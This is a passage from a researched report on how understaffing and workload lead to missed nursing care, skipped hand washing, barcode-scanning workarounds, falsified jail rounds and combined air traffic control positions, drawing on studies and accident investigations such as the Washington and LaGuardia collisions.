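That result is weak, and it is hard to reconcile with the finding that the number of assistant hours had no effect on the same patients. Dall'Ora and colleagues suggest that registered nurses may prioritise these checks even when tired, in which case fatigue would affect other tasks that the hospital did not log. Both studies also come from a single hospital, which had a royalty agreement with the software's supplier for part of the research period, according to the report on the wider project, *Nurse staffing levels, missed vital signs and mortality in hospitals* (Griffiths, Ball and colleagues, 2018).

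### Why some tasks survive

One explanation for the ranking is that nurses keep doing tasks that someone has ordered, that leave a record, and that quickly cause visible trouble if missed. They drop tasks whose benefits come later or go unrecorded. A missed glucose check leaves a gap in the chart and could soon put a diabetic patient in danger. Skipped mouth care raises the risk of pneumonia, but a patient who develops it days later may have a different nurse, and staff may not connect the illness to the missed care.

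Interviews with nurses support part of this explanation. *Legitimizing neglect* reports that staff in Norwegian nursing homes ranked tasks by how serious the consequences of neglect seemed and how soon they would follow. One nurse who had to give out medicines on three wards during a night shift did not get to residents' hearing aids or glasses. Chinese hospital nurses in *Task Allocation Under High Workload* put vital signs, changes in a patient's condition and key medication first, and sometimes delayed care that needed longer conversations. Papathanasiou, Tzenetidis and colleagues (2024) reviewed nine earlier reviews in *Missed Nursing Care; Prioritizing the Patient’s Needs* and also found that acute needs come first, although only four of the nine had examined how nurses set priorities.

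These nurses explain their choices by urgency and danger. It is harder to establish whether being ordered or recorded also makes a task less likely to be left undone, because the urgent tasks on a ward are usually the ones that doctors order and nurses log. Surveillance helps separate these explanations, since noticing a deterioration is urgent but watching a patient who turns out to be fine may leave no record. If urgency alone were enough, we would expect nurses to prioritize surveillance. Nurses in two intensive care units instead treated it as secondary, along with comfort and clinical records (*Care Perceptions in two ICU Nursing Care Delivery Models*), and it was among the most-missed tasks in Portugal in 2022. The low figure for confused patients in Romania is evidence to the contrary.

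Several other tasks don't fit the explanation well:

- **Medication.** Doctors order it, nurses log it, and a missed dose can do harm quickly, yet 28.5% of nurses in the combined surveys report missing it. Part of the reason may be that a late dose counts as missed. The South Korean survey asked whether nurses gave medicines within 30 minutes of the scheduled time, and 17% reported missing that. More of them (26%) reported failing to assess whether the medicine had worked.
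- **Documentation.** If records protect tasks, nurses should at least protect the record itself. But about a quarter of them report missing documentation in the combined surveys, and more than a third in South Korea. The questionnaire item there was "full documentation", so nurses may write down the essentials and skip the rest. In *Exploring the complex realities of nursing work in Kenya*, by contrast, nurses counted documentation among the tasks they had to do.
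- **Hand washing.** It usually leaves no record, and an infection takes days to appear, so nurses should drop it early. Only 18% report missing it, though this may be a task on which they are especially reluctant to admit lapses.
- **Discharge planning.** Most of its benefit comes after the patient has gone home, yet few nurses in the combined surveys report missing it, perhaps because the date of discharge acts as a deadline. Other research disagrees: *Strengthening tRansparent reporting of reseArch on uNfinished nursing CARE* lists it among the tasks that nurses most often leave unfinished.

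Ordering or scheduling a task does not ensure that nurses do it. The Romanian questionnaire defined the walking item as three times a day or as ordered, and turning a patient is scheduled every two hours, yet nurses report missing both more often than almost anything else. Logging a task does not guarantee that it happens on time either, as the English hospital's vital signs show.

The time and help a task needs may matter as much as records do. Taking someone's temperature is quick, but walking a frail patient down a corridor is slow and may need two people. This would fit the Romanian nurses' complaints about a lack of assistants. Nurses' views about which tasks are their job matter too. Sarpong and colleagues cite an Estonian study in which nurses did not consider helping patients with everyday activities, such as washing, to be part of their work.

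The order fits both accounts of overload, which disagreed about the role of importance. Hockey would say that nurses protect their main task, keeping patients alive, at the expense of secondary ones. But the protected tasks also tend to be short and have a set time or an alarm, and people favor tasks with these features in the model by Wickens and colleagues. *Exploring Factors Influencing Nursing Task Prioritization for Supportive Information System Design* raises a similar possibility, the mere-urgency effect, in which people choose urgent tasks over more important ones that can wait. To separate these explanations, a hospital could start logging a neglected task, such as walking patients, without making it more urgent, and see whether nurses did it more often. None of the surveys or record studies described here did this.

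### A trial of daily huddles

Few good trials have tested ways to reduce missed care. In one, reported in *Proactive huddles to reduce missed nursing care*, Vexler, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2025) randomly assigned five of a hospital's ten participating wards to hold short team meetings, or huddles, for three months. The other five carried on as usual.

On weekdays, the nurses on duty, usually about four, met for about five minutes at 11:30 a.m. and 7 p.m. In these huddles, each nurse described their current tasks, said what they expected to finish late or not at all, and asked for any help they needed. The nurse in charge then reassigned tasks. For example, a nurse who had no time to apply a pressure dressing could hand the job to a colleague. The huddles added no staff, so any benefit had to come from using the available time better.

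Before and after the three months, 180 nurses rated at the end of several shifts how often 22 activities were missed, from 1 (rarely) to 4 (always). The average rating fell from 1.59 to 1.49 on the wards with huddles and went from 1.59 to 1.62 on the others. Nurses on the huddle wards also became more aware of why care was missed, but this did not explain the improvement. Better communication and cooperation among colleagues explained part of it. Knowing that a task was about to be missed apparently helped little unless someone was free to do it.

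The improvement is small and less certain than the reported p-value (below 0.001) suggests. Vexler and colleagues randomised wards, but their statistical models accounted only for repeated answers from the same nurse, not for similarities between nurses on the same ward. With only five wards in each group, a new manager or a few easier months on one or two wards could have produced some of the difference. The study had no long-term follow-up to show whether the effect lasted.

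Vexler and colleagues also compared only the average across all 22 activities. The script for the huddles covered medication, repeated assessments and wound care, which nurses in many places already put first. The nurses may have become more punctual with these tasks without walking patients any more often. Because the nurses rated their own wards after three months of meetings about missed care, some of the improvement may be in what they reported rather than in the care they gave.

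## Workarounds, skipped checks and false records

Nurses usually admit in surveys that their patients are missing walks. It is harder to find out what happens to checks that the rules still require and managers assume staff are doing.

Suppose a nurse must scan a patient's wristband before giving a drug. Skipping the scan is an omission. Scanning a copy of the wristband taped to the door is a workaround, an informal way of getting the work done that bypasses a prescribed step. Signing a form that says the patient's identity was checked, when nobody checked it, creates a false record. The categories can overlap. Scanning the taped copy also creates a false record, because the computer logs the scan as if it had happened at the bedside.

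### Hand washing over a shift

Hospital staff are supposed to clean their hands whenever they enter or leave a patient's room, which can mean dozens of times a shift. *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work* (Dai, Milkman and colleagues, 2015) examined 13.7 million of these occasions, involving 4,157 caregivers at 35 hospitals. Units attached to soap and sanitiser dispensers read the caregivers' electronic badges, so the data did not depend on memory. According to Newswise, 65% of the caregivers were nurses and 4% were physicians.

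Caregivers' compliance with hand-washing rules fell by an estimated 8.7 percentage points between the start and end of a typical 12-hour shift. AHRQ PSNet's *The impact of time at work and time off from work* (2015), a summary of the study, gives average compliance of about 43% in the first hour and 35% in the last. Compliance fell more steeply when work was more intense. Caregivers washed more often after a longer break between shifts, especially if they had finished the previous shift with low compliance. Among those who had worked more hours in the preceding week, compliance fell more during a shift and improved more after a longer break.

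Dai suggested in Infection Control Today that tired staff concentrate on main tasks, such as assessing patients and giving medication, and treat hand washing as less important. That fits Hockey's account of overload, although dispenser data cannot show whether staff kept doing the main tasks as well as before.

Shortages often lead to long hours and intense shifts, so they probably lower compliance. But tiredness within a shift explains only a small part of the problem, because caregivers already missed about 57% of occasions in their first hour, compared with 65% in their last.

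Habit may explain more. Steiny Wellsjo (2021), in *Simple Actions, Complex Habits*, analysed 123 million occasions for hand-washing involving 13,606 workers at 32 hospitals and found a smaller fall in hand-washing over a 12-hour shift, of 5.9 points. The fall was 43% smaller among the workers who washed most reliably than among those who washed least reliably. Steiny Wellsjo argues that the reliable workers wash automatically when they enter a room, which takes no attention, so they keep doing it when tired.

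These habits depend on familiar surroundings. When workers covered a shift in another department, their compliance was 3 points lower, and it fell at least as much among reliable washers as among the others. Moving staff between departments to fill gaps can therefore weaken a check even if nobody works longer hours. Compliance was also 1.4 points lower after a long absence, such as a few weeks off. This is consistent with the finding by Dai and colleagues, who studied ordinary gaps between shifts. A longer rest between shifts may restore energy, while weeks away give a habit time to fade.

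Neither study measured whether the wards had enough staff. Saad, Henig and colleagues (2026), in *High Bed Occupancy Rates in Internal Medicine Departments*, came closer by studying nine departments of a Tel Aviv hospital where staffing was fixed, so that fuller wards meant more patients per worker. Across 12,736 occasions from 2017 to 2019, compliance was about 2% lower for every 10% rise in bed occupancy. For nurses alone the drop was under 1% and not statistically significant. (The difference between nurses and other staff was not significant either.)

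Overall compliance in Tel Aviv was 78%, far above the figures from the dispensers. The rules for counting an occasion were different, and trained observers stood in plain view on the wards. People wash more when they know someone is watching. Staff disagree about whether workload affects their hand hygiene. Of 69 who answered a survey in *Adherence to basic hygiene routines in an infectious disease setting*, 45% largely or completely agreed that it did, and 41% completely disagreed.

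### Getting past the barcode scanner

A barcode scan that a computer requires is harder to skip than a hand wash. In hospitals with barcode systems, a nurse scans the drug's packaging and the patient's wristband before giving a dose. The computer compares both with the prescription and raises an alert if they don't match. The nurse can enter a reason to override the alert or to proceed without a scan.

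In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied how staff used these systems at five US hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses give out drugs, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and took part in one hospital's analysis of how the process could fail. They also examined a month of override logs from four of the hospitals, covering more than 300,000 doses.

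They identified 15 kinds of workaround, in three groups:

- **Leaving out a step.** Nurses gave a drug without scanning the patient or the package, for example. When a high-risk drug needed a second nurse's confirmation, the second nurse sometimes confirmed it without looking.
- **Doing steps in the wrong order.** Nurses recorded a drug as given before the patient had swallowed it. If the patient then refused it, the record was wrong.
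- **Adding or changing a step.** Staff stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs, supply cupboards and their own belt rings. They carried scanned drugs for several patients on one trolley, or scanned one packet several times instead of scanning each packet in the dose.

Koppel and colleagues listed 31 probable causes, including inadequate staffing. Wristbands were soaked or chewed, batteries died, and some computer carts were too big for patients' rooms. One label reminding staff to scan a barcode covered that barcode. The evidence for inadequate staffing came only from interviews and the failure analysis, in which staff said they had no time to scan.

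Staff overrode the system for 10.3% of doses. The recorded reason was that the barcode would not scan for about three-quarters of these overrides, and that it was missing or damaged for another 16%. These reasons suggest that design and equipment matter far more than staffing, although a rushed nurse who gives up after one failed scan might record the same reason as a nurse who tried five times. The logs also miss the most worrying workarounds, such as scanning a copied wristband, which requires no override. Koppel and colleagues warn that the override counts do not measure how common each workaround or cause is.

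van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020), in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, had a better measure of workload. Observers in four Dutch hospitals accompanied 272 nurses, who did not know exactly what the observers were recording. The nurses used at least one workaround for 62.7% of 5,793 doses. On wards with six or more patients per nurse, the odds of a workaround were 5.6 times those on wards with five or fewer (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 10.8). If nurses on the better-staffed wards used workarounds for half of all doses, that would mean about 85% on the others.

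This is the strongest link between staffing and skipped checks in any of these studies, but some of it may reflect differences between hospitals. The hospitals averaged between four and seven patients per nurse and each used different software, and the analysis did not adjust for each hospital separately. The number of drugs per patient, another measure of workload, made no significant difference.

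Staff shortages and poor design can also make each other worse. In *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing*, pharmacists at a children's hospital described packages with several barcodes, only some of which worked. Staff who didn't know which one to scan had no time to try them all and might bypass the scan. Either more time or better packaging could have prevented this.

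### When breaking the rule is safer

Some workarounds protect patients. Koppel and colleagues describe a nurse who gives an urgently needed drug without stopping to scan it, and another who skips a scan to let a sleeping patient rest. An uncovered scanner would become contaminated in the room of a patient with a contagious infection, but a plastic cover may stop it from working. Whoever wrote the scanning rule probably did not anticipate any of these cases.

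*I know I shouldn't but …* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2025) places such cases in a wider debate in safety research. One school treats departures from procedure as a source of error. Another, known as Safety-II, holds that written rules cannot anticipate every situation and that safety also depends on people adapting. On this view, forcing everyone to follow an unworkable rule could do more harm than the workarounds. Nurses on the six Australian wards in the study saw workarounds both as the mark of an expert and as unsafe.

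Evidence also suggests that scanning works and that bypassing it is risky. In one year, users at four of the hospitals in Koppel's study apparently changed their planned action after 23,828 alerts about a mismatched drug or patient, nearly four for every 1,000 scans. In an earlier analysis of their Dutch data, van der Veen and colleagues found that workarounds were associated with medication errors. A nurse who copies a wristband benefits at once, but the danger comes later, when someone scans the copy for the wrong patient.

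Tolerating a workaround is therefore easiest to justify when it is rare and openly recorded. A nurse who gives an emergency drug without scanning it and enters the reason has broken the procedure but left an accurate record. A routine workaround, however, suggests that the rule, the equipment or the staffing needs to change. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration* reports that observers found departures from local policy in 48% of 2,008 infusions at 16 English hospital trusts. The share ranged from 10% at one trust to 100% at another, where the policy itself was probably part of the problem.

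Someone has to tell managers about a workaround, though. Debono and colleagues note that workarounds almost never appear in official documents, and some nurses in their study denied using or tolerating workarounds that the researchers routinely saw.

### Problems that nobody reports

In *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) examined what nurses do when something stops them from working as planned. Observers spent 239 hours with 26 nurses at nine hospitals, nearly all chosen for their reputation for excellent nursing. They recorded 28 errors and 166 problems, such as missing drugs, broken equipment and wrong information.

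For 93% of the problems, the nurses did only what they needed to do to keep caring for the patient. One who ran out of clean linen on a night shift took some from another unit, with extra for colleagues. Nobody found out why the linen had run out, and the other unit now had less. Nurses did something that might prevent a recurrence for only 7% of the problems, even though Tucker and Edmondson counted just telling someone about the problem. In one such case, a nurse returned a bed that an intensive care nurse had wrongly left on the ward, and rang that nurse's manager to explain the mistake. She began the call by saying she didn't want to get anyone in trouble.

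Tucker and Edmondson blame three features of hospital work that managers usually consider strengths. Nurses take personal responsibility for solving problems, units run with no spare staff, and managers leave nurses to run the ward themselves. Only the lack of spare staff concerns staffing levels. Tucker told the Harvard Gazette (2002) that after nurses had met their patients' needs, there was "nothing left over" for fixing the causes of problems. But nurses also found it gratifying to overcome an obstacle alone, and many believed their managers expected them to. Some had stopped making suggestions because nobody listened.

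The study doesn't show how much each of these matters, because it did not compare units with more and fewer staff. With more staff, nurses might have had time to report problems and still kept quiet. But leaving problems unreported makes a shortage worse. The nurses lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to failures that the hospital could have removed. That is about 7% of their time, or roughly one nurse in a team of 15.

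More recent evidence on the role of managers is suggestive but weak. Patel, Marrs and colleagues (2025), in *The Unexpected Costs of Cutting Costs*, tracked hand hygiene on 30 units at a Chicago hospital that cut its workforce by 4% in February 2024. The cuts affected nurse managers and their assistants but no bedside staff. Sensor-measured compliance fell from 45% to 41% in one building and from 61% to 57% in the other.

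Compliance fell by 3.8 points on units that lost their assistant managers and almost as much, 3.6 points, on units that kept them. Patel and colleagues suggest that losing assistant managers may have mattered most, because only the first fall was statistically significant. But something that affected the whole hospital, such as low morale after the cuts or a change of season, could explain both falls.

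### Rounds that existed only on paper

In the summer of 2019, the Metropolitan Correctional Center, a federal jail in Manhattan, was holding the financier Jeffrey Epstein on sex trafficking charges. After an incident on July 23, staff put him on suicide watch, and the jail's psychologists then decided he needed a cellmate. On August 9 the cellmate moved to another facility. Staff knew, but nobody arranged a replacement. Epstein died by suicide that night.

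Staff in Epstein's unit at the jail were supposed to walk past the cells every 30 minutes and count the inmates at set times. The Justice Department's internal watchdog found that they made no rounds after about 10:40 p.m. and had done none of the required counts since 4 p.m. (DOJ OIG, 2023). They had missed about 15 rounds in a row when Epstein was found at about 6:30 a.m. The round sheets and count slips showed the checks as completed.

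Fortune (2023) reported that both workers guarding Epstein that night were on overtime. One, who did not normally guard prisoners, was on a fifth straight day of overtime, and the other was working a mandatory second shift. According to Government Executive's *‘Serious failures’ handling Jeffrey Epstein’s custody highlight the staffing crisis* (2023), one of the two had worked 24 hours straight. An employee whose usual job was handling materials told investigators that nobody did the 10 p.m. count because they were all tired.

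Bureau of Prisons director Colette Peters accepted the recommendation from the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (OIG) to address staffing, but attributed the failures to employees neglecting their duties, "as opposed to a staffing shortage". The OIG found misconduct and dereliction of duty, and also listed staffing shortages among the bureau's long-standing problems.

Each explanation covers part of what happened. Exhaustion is a plausible reason for missing a round, but a tired guard can leave the record blank, so filling it in was a separate decision. Tiredness also doesn't explain well why nobody arranged a new cellmate. DOJ OIG found that other employees had created false records on earlier dates. Prosecutors charged two employees with falsifying records and dropped the charges after both complied with deferred prosecution agreements. They declined to prosecute the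 others.

One night is not enough to tell whether a fully staffed unit would have made its rounds. Answering that question would require comparing what guards did on well-staffed and short-staffed nights, and the unit's paperwork could not provide that comparison.

### What managers stop seeing

False records can hide the effect of short staffing. Suppose guards should make 16 rounds a night, and they make 15 with a full team but eight when they are two people short. Accurate sheets would show 94% of rounds completed on fully staffed nights and 50% on short-staffed ones, which is a strong argument for filling the vacancies. If the guards record every round as done, the sheets show 100% for both. A manager comparing them would conclude that the missing guards made no difference, and might decide that the unit needs fewer people. A researcher using the same sheets would report that staffing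 had no effect.

False records damage oversight more than blank ones. A skipped round puts inmates at risk that night, but a blank line in the log at least gives a supervisor a chance to send help. If an officer fills in the line anyway, the risk continues and the evidence for hiring more staff disappears.

Records can become false without anyone lying. A second nurse who confirms a drug without looking may see the confirmation as a formality, but the hospital's records then show two independent checks when there was only one. Auditors create the same problem when they mark a step complete before doing the work, a practice known as premature sign-off. Tucker and Edmondson warn managers not to assume that all is well because they hear of no problems.

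Records are more trustworthy when they don't rely on people to report their own work. Bedside devices revealed late vital signs checks in the English hospital, and dispenser sensors revealed missed hand washing. But staff can get around electronic records too, as some did by copying wristbands.

The Manhattan jail's security cameras could have provided an independent record. They sent live pictures to monitoring stations, but nearly all those in and around Epstein's unit had stopped recording in late July. The bureau had sent technicians from other facilities to upgrade the system, but according to Government Executive, progress was inconsistent because the jail sometimes used the technicians to fill in for missing guards.

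## Combining positions in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers work combined positions every day, meaning that one controller handles two or more control positions. When traffic is light, a tower's supervisor can close one position and give its work to a controller who is already working another. When traffic picks up, the supervisor brings in a second controller and splits the positions again. The FAA's staffing standard allows for this, since it doesn't assume that every position is open all day.

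A combined position is therefore not in itself a sign of a staff shortage. But a short-handed supervisor has reason to combine positions sooner and split them later, and may have nobody to call on when traffic picks up on a quiet evening.

Combining positions reduces the need for coordination. If one controller handles helicopters and another handles the runways, they have to agree on when a helicopter can cross the path of arriving airliners, whereas a controller working both positions can decide alone. Some controllers at Washington's Reagan National Airport told investigators that combining these positions reduced their workload for this reason and gave them a better picture of the traffic.

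The investigators worked for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which examines serious US transport accidents. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy also reported that the controllers saw benefits in keeping the positions separate, because a second person scans the traffic, the radio is less congested, and one controller can concentrate on helicopters.

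Combining two positions also creates a problem with radio frequencies. Each position normally has its own, and two people who transmit on the same frequency at once can block each other, so more calls get blocked if a tower moves every pilot to one frequency. Reagan National's controllers kept helicopters on a separate frequency even when one person worked both positions, which made it easier to split the positions again. All the pilots could hear the controller, but helicopter and airliner crews couldn't hear each other. Two pilots could also call the controller at the same moment.

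### The Washington collision

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Reagan National. All 67 people aboard died. One controller was working both the helicopter position and local control, which handles the runways and the airplanes using them.

The NTSB found that the tower had enough people for the supervisor to staff the two positions separately. The facility was below its overall staffing target, but a supervisor and four controllers were working in the tower, an adequate number under FAA rules. The collision is therefore evidence about the effects of combining positions rather than the effects of a staffing shortage.

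The helicopter was flying south on a published route that crosses the approach to runway 33. The airliner, American Airlines flight 5342, was heading for runway 1 until the controller asked its crew to switch to runway 33 to leave more room for departures. The airport's controllers usually kept helicopters and airplanes apart through visual separation, in which a pilot who can see the other aircraft takes responsibility for staying clear of it.

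This timeline of the last two minutes draws on Homendy's account and on *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a 2026 presentation by Brian Soper, the head of the NTSB's air traffic control group.

| Time before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 2 minutes | The controller tells the helicopter crew about flight 5342. They say they can see it and ask for visual separation, which he approves. |
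| 90 seconds | The controller now has 12 aircraft. An Air Force helicopter and another inbound airliner call him at the same time. |
| 45 seconds | The other airliner calls again, but a medical helicopter's call drowns it out. |
| 26 seconds | An automatic conflict alert goes off, with the two aircraft 1.6 miles apart. |
| 20 seconds | The controller asks the helicopter crew whether they have the airliner in sight. |
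| 17 seconds | He tells them to pass behind it, but someone in the helicopter presses a microphone key and blocks most of the instruction. They ask for visual separation again, and he approves it. |
| 0 | He is talking to the other airliner, which has called a third time, when the two aircraft collide. |

In the 20 minutes before the collision, the controller had between 7 and 12 aircraft to handle. He told investigators that he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes beforehand, when the number had risen to 10, and had thought about asking for the positions to be split. Then a helicopter left the area and the traffic seemed manageable. He said he would have asked if two more helicopters had arrived. When the number reached 12, he was in a two-minute stretch with 29 radio transmissions, which left little time to ask. With the positions split, one controller would have had seven airplanes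 at that moment and another five helicopters.

The controller told the helicopter crew about the airliner but never told the airliner's crew about the helicopter. He later said he had meant to return to that task, but others had priority. In Hollnagel's terms, he set the task aside while he still expected to catch up. Habit, as well as workload, may have contributed to the omission. Auditors who visited the tower before the accident had recorded cases in which helicopters flew close to arriving airplanes and controllers told neither crew about the other.

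When the conflict alert went off, FAA rules called for a safety alert to both crews, giving the other aircraft's position and, if feasible, an immediate action such as turning or climbing. Instead, the controller asked whether the helicopter crew had the airliner in sight. The NTSB noted that asking this takes less mental effort than composing a full alert, and that people under heavy workload have less capacity for unusual situations. But the question didn't help the crew find the airliner. They had probably picked out the wrong aircraft two minutes earlier, when flight 5342 was one of five airplanes approaching from the south in the dark. The NTSB concluded that a standard alert could have let either crew avoid the collision.

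As traffic grew, Sperandio's controllers also switched to methods that took less effort, but these were practised routines for ordinary arrivals. The Washington controller had to simplify during an emergency and left out the most important information.

The conflict alert was also a weak prompt. It was audible in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half hour before the accident, and earlier research estimated that 81% to 87% of such alerts are a nuisance. In the NTSB's companion presentation on human performance, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Katherine Wilson (2026) raised the concern that controllers had become desensitised to the alerts.

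#### The assistant and the supervisor

Two other people in the tower were supposed to be watching the same traffic. One, an assistant controller, was responsible for scanning the airspace and warning the local controller of conflicts. Because the positions were combined, she also had to monitor the helicopter frequency. When the alert sounded, she was writing down what the helicopters were doing. The NTSB concluded that she should have been watching the aircraft and that the notes could have waited until traffic eased.

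Her choice fits the model by Wickens and colleagues better than Hockey's theory. Watching for a conflict was the most important part of her job, but nothing prompts a person to keep looking at aircraft that seem well apart. Note-taking is easier, and every new radio call is a reminder to do it. But a single case can't settle that dispute, and she may have believed the notes were part of keeping track of the traffic.

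The supervisor decided whether to split the positions. He had been working for more than four hours, including over two as supervisor. Under their union agreement, controllers should not have to work more than two hours without a break, but the rule doesn't cover supervisors. He told investigators he hadn't needed to split the positions in the previous hour because they had only one helicopter at a time. The number of helicopters peaked at five.

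The NTSB concluded that long time on position and complacency had probably reduced the controller's alertness. Nobody measured his alertness that night, so this is an inference from his behaviour and from laboratory research in which people took longer to notice two aircraft on the same path at the same altitude after more than 90 minutes on task. The NTSB also judged from his recent sleep that he was unlikely to have been fatigued, so the supposed problem was hours of monitoring without a break rather than lack of rest.

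#### Why nobody knows the reason for combining

The tower had kept the two positions combined for more than five hours when the aircraft collided, and had separated them for less than an hour and a half that day. The positions were already combined when the supervisor came on duty. The NTSB could not determine why they had been combined, because in June 2024 the tower had dropped its requirement to record the reason.

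The rule on combining positions had weakened too. According to Soper, the tower's policy in 2016 was that the helicopter position "must be open". The wording became "must normally be decombined" in 2023 and "should normally be decombined" in 2024. Supervisors interpreted the softer wording in different ways.

A written reason might have made a supervisor reconsider leaving the positions combined for hours, although it would not have separated the aircraft. It would also have let managers see how often positions were left combined and whether a lack of staff was the cause. But even when the tower required records, auditors found that staff sometimes combined or split the positions without making one. The NTSB has since recommended that every FAA tower log each time another position is combined with local control, and give the reason.

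#### How much combining contributed

The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins its list of the accident's causes with the FAA's placement of a helicopter route very close to an approach path, the FAA's failure to act on earlier warnings, and a reliance on visual separation. After a near collision in the same place in 2013, a group of tower staff proposed moving or removing the route, but the FAA chose not to. The NTSB lists the high workload of the combined positions later, as an additional causal factor.

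Other things went wrong that a second controller could not have corrected. The helicopter's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, so the crew thought they were below the route's maximum altitude when they were above it. Poor radio reception also kept them from hearing the word "circling", a clue that the airliner would approach from an unexpected direction.

The NTSB concluded that the positions should have been separate given the traffic, but said only that the helicopter crew "might have received" a better and earlier advisory from a dedicated controller.

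### LaGuardia

Combining controller positions was part of the normal night schedule at New York's LaGuardia Airport. At 11:37 p.m. on March 22, 2026, an Air Canada Express jet hit a fire truck there while landing. Both pilots died, and according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026), six people were seriously injured and 33 had minor injuries.

Two controllers were in the tower, the standard number for that shift. The local controller was responsible for the runways. The other was working ground control, which directs aircraft and vehicles on the taxiways. That controller was also the controller in charge, who supervises the tower when no manager does. According to an early account, Michigan Public's *An air traffic controller was juggling extra roles* (2026), the same controller was also giving departing pilots their clearances.

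That evening the controller in charge was dealing with an airliner that had twice abandoned its takeoff and then declared an emergency because of an odour on board. *NTSB Prelim* (Ryan) reports that the local controller was meanwhile transmitting on both the ground and local frequencies. For a few minutes, one person was handling both the runway and the vehicles that needed to cross it, work the tower had divided between two people. Delayed flights had also pushed traffic after 10 p.m. to more than double the scheduled level.

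The fire truck was on its way to that emergency. Twenty-five seconds before the crash, its crew asked to cross the runway. The local controller cleared them five seconds later, when the jet was little more than 100 feet above the ground. Nine seconds before impact, he told them to stop. One firefighter heard the words "stop, stop, stop" but did not at first know who they were for, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *LaGuardia firefighter heard ‘stop, stop, stop’ before deadly crash* (2026). The tower's surface surveillance system gave no alert. The truck had no transponder, and several emergency vehicles were too close together for the system to track reliably.

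It is still unclear whether combining the jobs caused the mistake. Homendy said in March that two controllers often cover several jobs on midnight shifts, but asked whether this made sense at an airport as busy as LaGuardia. Long-term understaffing seems a weaker explanation, because the airport had 33 of its target 37 controllers, with seven more in training, and the shift had as many controllers as planned.

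In August 2026, sources told ABC News that the FAA wanted to fire two other controllers who had gone home early that night, reportedly by about an hour (ABC News' *FAA looking to fire LaGuardia air traffic controllers after deadly March collision* (2026)). It is unclear from news reports whether either was due to be at work at the time of the crash. If either was, the tower may have had fewer controllers present than its schedule showed.

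The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. *2 air traffic controllers left work early the night of crash*, a late-August CNN story carried by KSL, put the final report at least six months away. ABC News gave a range of 12 to 24 months.

### Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing collided at about 35,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board the two planes died, most of them children. A single controller was doing all the work, and several of the systems that should have supported him were unavailable.

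Skyguide, the Swiss air navigation company, was controlling the airspace from Zurich. Two controllers were on duty, but one was resting, as was customary when night traffic was light, leaving the other to cover two workstations with different radio frequencies. Technicians were upgrading the radar system, which had disabled the on-screen conflict warning. The main telephone lines were also off, and the backup line was faulty.

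A delayed airliner then needed guidance to the nearby airport at Friedrichshafen. The controller turned to the second workstation and repeatedly tried to phone the airport, without success. Meanwhile, controllers at the German centre in Karlsruhe saw the other two aircraft converging but couldn't reach Zurich by phone.

The Zurich controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the aircraft's collision avoidance systems instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

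Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reported in 2004 that the controller had noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew had kept descending against the advice of their collision-avoidance system. It also faulted Skyguide's managers for tolerating, over several years, the practice of leaving one controller alone at night. As in Washington, a second controller was on duty and could have taken one of the positions.

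One person can cover two quiet workstations for hours without trouble. At Überlingen, nobody was watching the first workstation when the second needed attention, and the alarm and telephone that might have compensated were both degraded. The alarms at Washington and LaGuardia also gave little protection. A tower without its second observer depends more on such equipment, so planned maintenance is a poor time to combine positions.

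### MITRE's study of 40 airports

These accidents can't show how risky it is to combine jobs, because controllers also do so on many nights without an accident. An estimate of the risk has to include ordinary hours. Berk Öztürk attempted one in 2026 for MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government. In *Counterfactual Safety Modeling*, he compared hours when a tower had a dedicated supervisor with hours when the person in charge was also controlling traffic, as at LaGuardia. He did not test combined control positions like those in Washington.

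Öztürk's study covered 40 US airports from September 2023 to November 2024, with about 14.5 million takeoffs and landings and 317 runway incursions of any severity, or roughly one incursion per 46,000 takeoffs and landings. FAA records showed when a controller was doubling as supervisor but not when a dedicated supervisor was on duty, so Öztürk assumed one was present whenever no controller was doubling up.

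To measure workload, Öztürk estimated the range of traffic each airport would normally handle in an hour, given its staffing, weather, daylight and the runways in use. Workload was the percentile of the actual traffic within that range. If Boston would typically handle 15 arrivals with a certain number of controllers and did handle 15, its arrival workload was at the 50th percentile.

A second model estimated the probability $p$ that a takeoff or landing involves an incursion. In simplified notation:

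$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + s + k\,r + w + a + d$$

Here $b$ is the airport's baseline, $s$ is the effect of supervision in the given light and weather, and $w$, $a$ and $d$ are the effects of workload, arrival rate and departure rate. The rarity score $r$ is 1 for a runway configuration in use 1% of the time or less, 0.5 for one in use 2% of the time, and so on, and $k$ is its effect. The effects $w$, $a$, $d$ and $k$ all depend on supervision.

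#### Workload and supervision

Öztürk found no clear relationship between workload and incursions. The estimates went up and down across the five workload levels, and he thought random variation was the best explanation. Incursions did increase with arrivals, even when staffing rose in proportion.

The workload result is weak evidence that high workload is safe. Öztürk compared each airport only with itself, so an airport that was short of staff throughout the period would get an average workload score. Kc and Terwiesch's measure of hospital overwork had the same problem. The data were also hourly totals and didn't show which positions were open. In Washington, the traffic grew from manageable to 12 aircraft within minutes, which an hourly total could easily hide.

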